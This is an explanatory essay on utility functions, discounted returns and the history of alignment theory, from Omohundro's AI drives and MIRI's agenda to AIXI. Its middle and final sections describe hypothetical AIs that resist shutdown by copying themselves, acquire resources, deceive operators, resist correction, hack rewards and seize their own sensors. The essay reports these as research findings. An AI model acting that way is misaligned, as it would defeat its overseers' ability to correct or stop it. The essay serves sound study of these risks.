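# Utility functions in alignment theory and discounted rewards in reinforcement learning

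## Utility, reward and discounting: the basic ideas

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Much of its early theory used a description of agents from economics and decision theory, in which an agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The description looks different in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. There, the agent receives a reward at each step and aims to maximise the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones counting for less.

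According to *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay on how far each converts into the other, most of the background knowledge of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of mathematical work on alignment, and of similar groups concerns utility functions, while reward functions prevail in reinforcement learning. An argument about the dangers of utility maximisers may therefore not apply to the systems that engineers train. Checking whether it does takes some care, because the two formalisms overlap more than their vocabularies suggest, and people who contrast them are often contrasting several things at once.

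### Preferences, gambles and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walk can end with the walker dry but encumbered (utility 5), wet (utility 0), or dry and unencumbered (utility 10). The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the umbrella comes along. In general the expected utility of an act A is

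EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o.

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it to represent preferences, so one outcome has more utility than another for a given agent exactly when the agent prefers it. This definition does not imply that agents are selfish. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function that assigns a higher number to the donation.

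The best choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Suppose the three outcomes score 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10. The ranking is the same, with dry and unencumbered at the top and wet at the bottom. But leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. In the first version, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes, so the walker should go without it only if the chance of a dry day is above one half. In the second version, it is a third of the way up, so a 40% chance of a dry day is enough. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, preserves these proportions and never changes a decision, but other changes can, even when they preserve the ranking.

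A utility function therefore represents preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. A gamble, or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences exactly when the way the agent compares gambles meets four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these conditions with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

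- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana counts as a judgement. Having no view at all does not, and some philosophers think that people are in just that position when they compare virtues such as justice and mercy.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate. Preferences do not run in circles.
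- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better. Take two coins of identical weight. One pays an apple on heads, the other a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, however the coins are weighted. Historically this was the condition that people doubted.
- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some weighted coin that pays one or the other is exactly as good as a banana for certain. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every difference in odds.

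An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks all gambles by the expected value of some function u on outcomes. That function is unique up to the rescaling just described.

The construction behind the theorem assigns the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between the banana and some weighted coin that pays either an apple or a chocolate. The banana's utility is that coin's probability of paying an apple, so if the coin pays an apple 70% of the time, the banana has a utility of 0.7. By independence, the coin can replace the banana inside any larger gamble. Every gamble therefore reduces to a single overall chance of getting an apple, and the agent chooses the gamble with the highest chance.

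An agent that meets the theorem's four conditions behaves as if it maximised u, whether or not anything inside it computes u. More important for what follows, the theorem puts no restriction on what an outcome is. An outcome could be the complete state of the world at midnight next Friday, or everything that happens between now and then. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives whole trajectories as an example of outcomes, and Bowling and colleagues state the theorem directly for sequences of observations and actions. The theorem holds in each case, so knowing that an agent maximises expected utility does not tell us whether its preferences concern the final state of the world or how the world gets there.

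### Markov decision processes and the discounted return

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward.

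In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Whether this holds depends on how the modeller describes the state. If a delivery robot's battery is running down, its position alone is not a sufficient state, because the battery level also affects whether a move succeeds or strands the robot. Adding the battery level to the state makes the model Markov again.

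A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy produces a history, also called a trajectory: state, action, next state, next action, and so on. Many agents see only part of the world, in which case their history is a sequence of observations and actions, and the policy may draw on all of it. Each history has a return, the sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

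Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and with γ = 1 all rewards weigh the same. For values in between, the agent gives up some later reward to get some sooner. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Maximising expected return is a form of maximising expected utility. A policy, together with the transition probabilities, fixes how likely each history is, so it is a gamble in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, with histories as its outcomes. The return gives each history a number, which we can treat as its utility, U(history) = Σ γ^t r_t. Choosing the policy with the highest expected return is therefore choosing the gamble with the highest expected utility. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes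 maximising summed expected rewards as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

A discounted return is a utility function over histories, so the ideal reinforcement learning agent is an expected-utility maximiser. It optimises no less relentlessly than the agents that utility theory describes. The two theories can differ in the kind of utility function they use and in what they use it for.

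### A robot with parcels

Suppose a delivery robot has two options. It can deliver one parcel now, for a reward of 1 at step 0, or spend ten steps fetching a van and then deliver ten parcels together, for a reward of 10 at step 10. Either way, the episode then ends.

With γ = 0.9, the van is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49 when the robot chooses, so the robot fetches it. With γ = 0.7, the van is worth only 10 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.28, so the robot sets off with its single parcel. Its choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.79. A second robot gets no rewards along the way, and its utility is the number of parcels that have reached their destinations in the final state of the world. It would pick the van even if fetching it took ten thousand steps.

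| What the robot maximises | One parcel now | Ten parcels at step 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 3.49 | van |
| Return with γ = 0.7 | 1 | 0.28 | one parcel |
| Return with γ = 1 | 1 | 10 | van |
| Parcels delivered in the final state | 1 | 10 | van |

The two robots that discount have the same reward function but make opposite choices, because they rank the two histories in opposite orders. Rescaling a utility function by a positive factor cannot reverse its ranking, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern standard the robots have different utility functions. The discount factor therefore helps determine an agent's preferences, just as the rewards do.

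Discounting also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose the van sometimes fails to start, and the robot then delivers nothing. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth making only if the van starts at least 29% of the time (1 divided by 3.49). The robot that counts parcels in the final state will make the trip if the chance is above 10%. The length of a step matters too. If each step lasted twice as long, fetching the van would take five steps, and at γ = 0.7 its ten parcels would be worth 1.68, so the robot would now fetch it. We therefore can't tell much about how patient an agent is from its discount factor unless we also know the step length.

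### Four differences that are easy to confuse

When people contrast "utility" with "reward", they may be talking about what gets a score, whether scores are added together, whether they are discounted, or whose function it is. These can vary separately, so an argument that depends on one may be unaffected by a change in another.

*Utility versus Reward function* defines a reward function as a function of the agent's past actions and observations, and a utility function as a function of states of the world. In the table above, the undiscounted return and the count of parcels in the final state agree. They differ if the robot delivers a parcel, takes it back and delivers it again, since that history contains two rewards but ends with one delivered parcel. They also differ if the robot's scanner registers a delivery that never took place, which raises a score based on observations but not one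 based on the state of the world.

Scoring only the final state is also awkward, because it ignores how the agent gets there. A commenter on the essay described two worlds, the second better than the first, where the only way to get from one to the other is to kill everyone and replace them with happier people. An agent that scores only the final state would do it. Another commenter suggested letting utility depend on the entire history of states, which the theorem permits. The essay's "worlds" already contain more than a snapshot, because each includes the agent and its full record of observations. "Utility over world states" can therefore mean a function of one instant or of something close to a whole history, and the two support quite different conclusions.

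A return is the sum of separate amounts from each step. Suppose the ten parcels hold the parts of one machine, which is useless unless all ten arrive. A utility function over histories can assign 10 to the full set and 0 to anything less. A reward of 1 per parcel cannot do this, because a robot that delivers nine still gets 9. The designer can fix this by giving a reward only when the last part arrives, provided that the state tracks how many have arrived. The essay proves that if rewards may depend on the whole history so far, utility functions and reward functions are interchangeable for an agent that knows how many steps it has, but that with unlimited steps some utility functions have no matching reward function.

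Discounting is optional in both formalisms. A chess program can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a draw, with γ = 1, so that nothing is discounted. Economists who model saving often add up the utility of each year's consumption, giving later years less weight, without any reward signal in the model. Bowling and colleagues use a formula in which the discount factor may change from step to step. A constant factor below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, a factor of 1 throughout gives a plain total, and a factor of 0 excludes all later rewards, as the end of a game does.

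Utility and reward functions also differ in their role, regardless of their shape. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function summarises preferences the agent already has, and the agent never receives any utility. In engineering, a programmer usually writes the reward function to train a system. The training algorithm runs the robot, computes the return, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Bowling and colleagues accordingly distinguish the case where the preferences belong to the agent from the case where they belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them.

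After training, the programmer can delete the reward function and the robot will go on delivering parcels. Its preferences, if "preferences" is the right word, now belong to the trained robot, and Levine cautions that they often do not match the reward, especially where the robot's surroundings differ from those it trained in. "This system maximises reward" can therefore mean either that training pushed the system towards high scores or that the system itself ranks its options by the score they will bring. The parcel arithmetic is the same in both cases, but only the second is a claim about what the robot would do if someone offered it a quicker way to raise its score than delivering parcels.

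## How alignment research came to reason with utility functions

Alignment researchers borrowed the utility function from economics, and most of the texts that made it their standard tool appeared between 2007 and 2014. In these texts, they usually assigned utility to a whole future or history, and seldom to the state of the world at a single moment. Their utility functions were therefore closer to the return in reinforcement learning than the phrase "utility over world states" suggests. The main difference was that alignment researchers used utility functions to predict how machines that nobody had yet built would behave.

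### From economics to AI textbooks

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers gambles with known odds, such as bets at a roulette wheel. In a horse race, nobody knows the true odds, and sensible people can disagree about them. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He showed that if an agent's preferences between acts whose consequences depend on an unknown fact, such as which horse is fastest, meet certain conditions, the agent behaves as if it had a utility function over consequences and a personal probability for each possibility. For example, suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and is indifferent between two gambles. One gives an apple with a known chance of 60%, the other gives an apple if a certain horse wins, and both give a banana otherwise. The agent then treats the horse's chance of winning as 60%.

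In Savage's theory, an agent has a utility function for its values and a probability function for its beliefs, and either can change while the other stays fixed. Much of the later argument about AI depends on that separation.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig took the same view in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They organised the field around the rational agent, which takes whatever action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The measure applies to the environment's sequence of states. For decisions over time, they wrote the utility of such a sequence as a sum of rewards, with or without discounting. Reinforcement learning and alignment theory therefore share an origin. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats "reward" and "utility" as two forms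 of a single preference-based approach, which draws on rational choice theory and statistical decision theory.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems, gave the first detailed argument that utility functions can lead to dangerous behaviour. He presented it at the Singularity Summit in September 2007 and published it the next year in the proceedings of a small conference on artificial general intelligence. His main example was a chess program. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro 2007), the program's utility function is the total number of games it wins in a given future, so it is defined over histories and has no discounting.

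The argument begins with a system that can change its own software or hardware. Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* that such a change affects everything the system does afterwards, so gains in efficiency last forever, as does the damage from an accidental change of goal. He concluded that the system would study itself closely before altering anything and work out exactly what its goals were.

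Omohundro then argued that a self-improving machine would remove its own inconsistencies. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without getting anywhere it likes better. Animals have similar weaknesses. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution removes such a weakness only if the situation comes up often enough to matter. A self-improving machine could look for its weaknesses in advance, and Omohundro thought it would end up as an expected-utility maximiser. Later critics dispute this step, but the rest of the argument depends only on its conclusion.

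Suppose, then, that an agent with utility function U considers replacing it with another function, V. Let π_U be the policy it will follow if it keeps U, and π_V the policy it will follow if it switches. The agent has to decide with the function it has now, so it judges both policies by U:

E[U given π_U] ≥ E[U given π_V]

The inequality holds because π_U is by definition the best available policy as measured by U, and π_V is one of the alternatives. Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent to which an arsonist suggests the goal of burning books. The agent would be content to burn books after the change, but it refuses because its present utility function values books and assigns no value to its future contentment as an arsonist.

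The inequality assumes that the stored utility function affects the world only through the agent's later choices. Omohundro listed three exceptions where this assumption fails. First, a utility function could directly reward the agent for storing a different function, though he thought this too odd for anyone to want to build. Second, the function could take up so much memory that deleting its unused parts would free useful space. Third, other agents could read the function. If they see that an agent has come to value revenge even when taking it harms the agent itself, they may be deterred from attacking, which could leave the agent better off even by its original utility function. Omohundro credited this last case to Carl Shulman, another early writer on AI risk.

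The argument that the chess robot would resist shutdown is simpler. Suppose it expects to win one game a day for the next thousand days if left running, but its operators plan to switch it off tonight. If it lets them, it wins no more games, whereas if it spends ten days copying itself to other machines, it wins 990. It prefers the second outcome because it wins more games, even if it has no fear of death and its programmer never thought about shutdown.

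The same argument applies to resources, because any computation or physical task takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and having more of them helps with almost any goal. A chess program therefore has a reason to acquire hardware and eventually, in Omohundro's example, to build a spaceship, because most matter and energy lie beyond the Earth. He added that this holds especially for systems with a very long time horizon. The delivery robot faces the same choice on a smaller scale when it decides whether to spend ten steps fetching a van, and a low enough discount factor makes the detour not worthwhile.

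Not every utility function leads to these results. A program that counts only games won before Friday gains no utility from surviving into Saturday. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) therefore called the behaviours "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In his 2007 talk he suggested goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain. He was more pessimistic about forbidding self-modification, because a system that could not edit its own code might build a proxy to run the improved version, and he thought there were too many such workarounds to block one by one.

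The conclusions depend on different features of the utility function. The inequality holds for any utility function over histories, including a discounted return. The argument for building spaceships works only if the agent also gives enough weight to the distant future. Omohundro based these conclusions on a deduction from economic theory, supported by analogies, rather than on experiments.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

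Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached similar worries by another route. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this was a mistake, and the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem. In Savage's framework, which separates beliefs from values, greater intelligence gives an agent more accurate beliefs and better plans, but the agent can use them to pursue any utility function.

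Yudkowsky also applied the idea to people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay from the alignment community, restates this as the hypothesis that each person's values would converge to some utility function, given enough time and resources for reflection. Yudkowsky's original version added that everyone's values would converge to roughly the same place. In this use, the utility function is a target for the AI's designer, not a prediction of how the AI will behave.

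The same essay distinguishes this hypothesis from three others that people confuse with it. The first is that the earliest AI with general human-level abilities will behave as if it maximised a utility function. The second is that AI systems will behave more like utility maximisers as their abilities grow beyond human level. The third is that utility functions are a useful model of the preferences people have today, before any idealised reflection. A researcher can accept one of these hypotheses and reject the rest. Omohundro, for instance, thought that economic theory would describe self-improving machines much better than it describes humans.

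The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Omohundro's drives into a general thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. He called the second claim instrumental convergence. The shared means he listed included self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

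Bostrom assumed less about agents than Omohundro did. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he said that self-preservation follows when an agent's goals concern the future. An agent could fit that description without meeting all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so refuting the claim that advanced AI must maximise expected utility would weaken Omohundro's version of the argument more than Bostrom's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to utility functions when he discussed how to give a machine values, and described them as assigning a value to each outcome or, more generally, to each possible world.

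### MIRI's research agenda

The most systematic work in this tradition is Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which MIRI introduced on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein cited Omohundro for the claim that almost all goals are better met with more resources, and Bostrom for the resulting incentives to deceive operators and resist correction. They took these incentives as the default and asked what a designer would need to know to build a system without them.

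Alignment researchers began with the standard method of writing some preferences as a utility function U, then calculating the expected utility of running an agent A. Summed over possible outcomes o, this is EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o). Most of their research agenda consists of reasons why nobody knows what these symbols mean for a machine that is itself part of the world.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted the outcomes, o, to be histories of the environment rather than the agent's observations, because an agent that scores its own observations may seize control of its sensors. But scoring the environment makes even a simple goal hard to write down. Suppose the agent should produce as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world turns out to be a quantum theory in which carbon atoms are not basic objects, something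 has to identify the diamonds in that model. Soares and Fallenstein called this the ontology identification problem.

Assigning probabilities is no easier. Existing theory treats the agent as separate from the world it learns about, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside that world. It also can't work out everything that its knowledge implies. For example, suppose a complicated machine drops a ball into one of two chutes. An agent may know exactly how the machine works and still not know where the ball will land, because tracing every lever would take too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows where the ball will land.

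The phrase "given A" also needs explaining, because a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "if it took another action" would mean. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that holds the copy's move fixed will defect, because defecting gains it 1 whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same code and also defects, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. The dispute is over how to calculate the consequences of an action, and two agents with identical utility functions can act differently because they calculate them differently.

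Soares and Fallenstein did not think that anyone could write human intentions out in full as a utility function U, so they proposed that the machine learn them. But it might learn something simpler. A system trained on many examples of happy people labelled "good" might apply the label to anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build smiling dolls. Even a system that understood what its designers meant might not act on it, just as people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and use contraception anyway.

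Since mistakes in U are likely, the agenda also called for agents that let people correct them, a property it called corrigibility. The test case was the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to prevent anyone from pressing it. The agenda argued that adding a penalty for deception would not be enough, because the agent would still gain by resisting correction and would look for ways around the definition of "deception".

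Self-improvement raised a further difficulty, which Omohundro had mostly passed over. An agent can't check a smarter successor by predicting its every move, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general terms. This is hard for agents that reason by formal proof, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, or that of a successor that uses the same system. MIRI's page for the full set of papers, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists a companion paper for most of these topics, including *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and *Corrigibility*, both from 2015.

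### Why study ideal agents

Omohundro used the abstraction because he thought it applied however a machine was built. He said in 2008 that his argument covered neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, because all of them would face the same pressures. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge to a single architecture, which von Neumann's economics describes. If so, a theorist could study that architecture without knowing how a system would reach it.

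Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made a more modest case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a revised version of the agenda. They wrote that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems could not start without working designs for such systems, but that researchers could meanwhile study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. They did not claim that real systems would be ideal agents, but compared ideal agents to the perfect chess player Claude Shannon described in 1950, which searches the complete tree of possible moves. No computer can run that search, but practical chess programs approximate it, and engineers would struggle to justify their shortcuts without knowing what they approximate.

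Soares and Fallenstein also thought theory might come too late. Researchers could build very capable systems from heuristics they did not understand, and anyone was unlikely to be able to align such systems. This description fits deep learning, at least in the lack of understanding. It also makes the agenda's date less of an excuse for not focusing on neural networks. In 2007 few people expected neural networks to dominate the field, but by the end of 2014 they had been winning image-recognition contests for two years. The agenda still took its opening example of unexpected behaviour from a 2002 experiment, in which a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillator instead used circuit-board tracks as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers.

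A reader objected at the time, in the comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, that safety theory and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The agenda addressed this sort of worry by arguing that work done in advance may turn out to be irrelevant, but that waiting until the last minute is worse. That argument justifies starting early but doesn't show that the ideal agent is the right thing to start with. The chess comparison assumes what is in question. Shannon's perfect player and a practical chess program share the goal of winning under fixed rules, but a trained system may not have a goal that it pursues imperfectly, as the practical program does.

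Commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* disagreed about what made utility theory persuasive. One defended it as an account of what a person can coherently value on reflection, even though it describes actual behaviour badly, and thought the arguments for it had convinced economists. Another replied that economists had really been convinced by the tractable mathematics and by their envy of physics. Nobody in the exchange offered historical evidence for these opinions about economists' motives.

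### Reinforcement learning enters the discussion

The early work was done at some distance from mainstream machine learning. Omohundro wrote from his own company. MIRI supported Soares and Fallenstein's research and published their agenda as a technical report, which mostly refers readers to other MIRI reports for further discussion of the open problems. Some of this distance was deliberate, because Soares and Fallenstein chose "uncrowded" topics that ordinary AI research was unlikely to settle.

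It is harder to establish how far apart the two communities were in their thinking, and nobody appears to have surveyed the question. The remark in *Utility versus Reward function* about MIRI's background knowledge is the 2018 impression of one insider, Stuart Armstrong, who worked with MIRI on the shutdown problem. The agenda was certainly written with knowledge of reinforcement learning. It discussed reward functions at some length, chiefly as an example of what not to give a superintelligent agent.

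The field's vocabulary changed in 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities described accidents that a cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning could cause. It might knock over a vase while crossing the room, or earn its reward by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it, which is called reward hacking. MIRI moved in the same direction that year with Taylor (2016), which set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems and noted that many already interested the wider machine-learning community.

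In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how to train a system with a reward function learned from human judgements instead of written by hand. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. An algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the system to maximise it. Fitting the function required a model of how people choose, which the researchers took from the theory of rational choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give its general form, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfect maximisation as β grows. For clips, U is the sum of the rewards along the clip. If one clip totals 3 and the other 2, then with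 β = 1 the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time.

When alignment researchers adopted rewards, they kept the utility function but used it to model the person giving the feedback, writing it as a sum of rewards. Some researchers also worked in both areas. Christiano had written a technical report for MIRI in 2014 and had worked with Yudkowsky and others on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving theorems about each other's code. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the whole approach, observe that researchers still typically describe the failure of a trained system as a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one its designers intended. That description assumes that training produces a utility function.

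### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it shifted most of its effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that this research had largely failed. A small team continued working on agent foundations throughout. In 2023 MIRI decided to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* said that the Agent Foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. It did not say that the theory was wrong, or that ideal agents had proved a poor guide to trained systems. Management had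 considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. A commenter on the newsletter asked why an organisation that campaigned for a pause in AI development would stop sponsoring the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. Another employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency across AI, but stressed that this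 was a personal opinion.

By December 2024, MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public. It still supported some alignment research but now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI development.

Mathematical work of this kind continued elsewhere. The *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* (2024) reported further research on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that represent their uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It also reported hopes of funding from ARIA, a British government research funder. By September 2026 several former MIRI researchers were also working together again, at an organisation called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as his colleagues there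 and said that they would continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. His reason, which is close to the one Soares and Fallenstein gave in 2014, is that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, while AI researchers cannot yet do that for the minds they are building.

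## Why early theorists distrusted reward signals

In 2011 and 2012, theorists studying an ideal reinforcement learner called AIXI had already worked out Soares and Fallenstein's worry about agents that seize control of their own sensors. Their papers helped turn alignment research from rewards towards utility functions over the world. But their arguments count against any score that depends only on what the agent observes, including some utility functions.

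### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the best possible agent for an unknown environment. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter xi (ξ), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. It has no built-in model of its environment, so it assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each candidate environment ν starts with a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A candidate whose program is ten bits shorter than another's therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight. Candidates then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict what the agent observes.

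The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected discounted return,

V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …],

where γ_t is the weight of the reward at step t. The weights must add up to a finite number. The ordinary discount γ^t is one choice, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) also covers an agent with a fixed lifetime, which ignores everything after its last step. AIXI starts out with the policy that has the highest value averaged over all the candidates:

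π* = the policy π that maximises Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν).

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the same rule step by step. The agent considers each action, averages over what it might then observe, assumes it will take the best action after that, and repeats this calculation for each step to the end of its life.

No computer can carry out this calculation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", though he argued that it could learn any learnable task. He and Shane Legg had defined a measure of intelligence as the expected total reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper bound. This makes AIXI useful for studying goals, because poor prediction or planning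 can't be the cause of its misbehaviour.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

In Hutter's mathematics, the agent receives its reward along with each observation. In a delivery robot, the reward would come through a scanner, a cable and some memory, and the robot might be able to reach all three. The environments that AIXI considers include some in which a particular action makes the reward input read 1 forever. If the evidence favours one of these, the formula gives that action the highest value, because it has no term for parcels or anything else the reward was meant to track. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

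Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this into a calculation. They gave the agent a "delusion box", a device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent, following a program that the agent supplies. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box pays 1 if the box exists, so it is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if it earns a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

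P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

A robot that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest deliveries will start using the box when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it averages 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. The robot needs less than 100% confidence whenever honest deliveries average less than the maximum reward, and it can become more confident by exploring.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that has a goal but no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, and this value halves with each step of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal takes ten steps, while using the delusion box to fake the right observations takes three. The agent will then use the box if it assigns a probability above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128, to the box working. The agent deludes itself even though it has a utility function, because that function depends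 only on observations. Discounting strengthens the incentive here because faking the observations takes fewer steps.

A third agent, which tries to predict its next input, uses the box to feed itself an easily predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

The paper then places the agent's own code inside the environment, where something could change it. In a simplified case, the code is either the original program or a replacement that always sets the reward to 0. A reward maximiser with a delusion box then gets the full reward exactly when its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The agent can still be dangerous while deluding itself, because it still receives true information about its surroundings and has a strong reason to deal with threats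 to its code.

Ring and Orseau did not have full proofs for most of their results, so they called them "statements" supported by "arguments". Their survival result also depends on there being only two possible programs. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to general intelligence. Such an agent would behave as designed, but few people would want an agent designed to seek knowledge rather than to do practical tasks such as delivering parcels.

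### Dewey's utility over histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning agents would change their environments to obtain rewards whether or not this served their designers' goals. He proposed removing the reward from the agent's objective. The designer supplies a utility function U over interaction histories, and the agent picks the action a that maximises

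Σ P(h given the past and a) × U(h),

summed over complete histories h of actions and observations. If nobody can write U down, the agent can start with several candidates and treat its observations as evidence about which is right. It then replaces U(h) with the average Σ P(U given h) × U(h) over the candidates.

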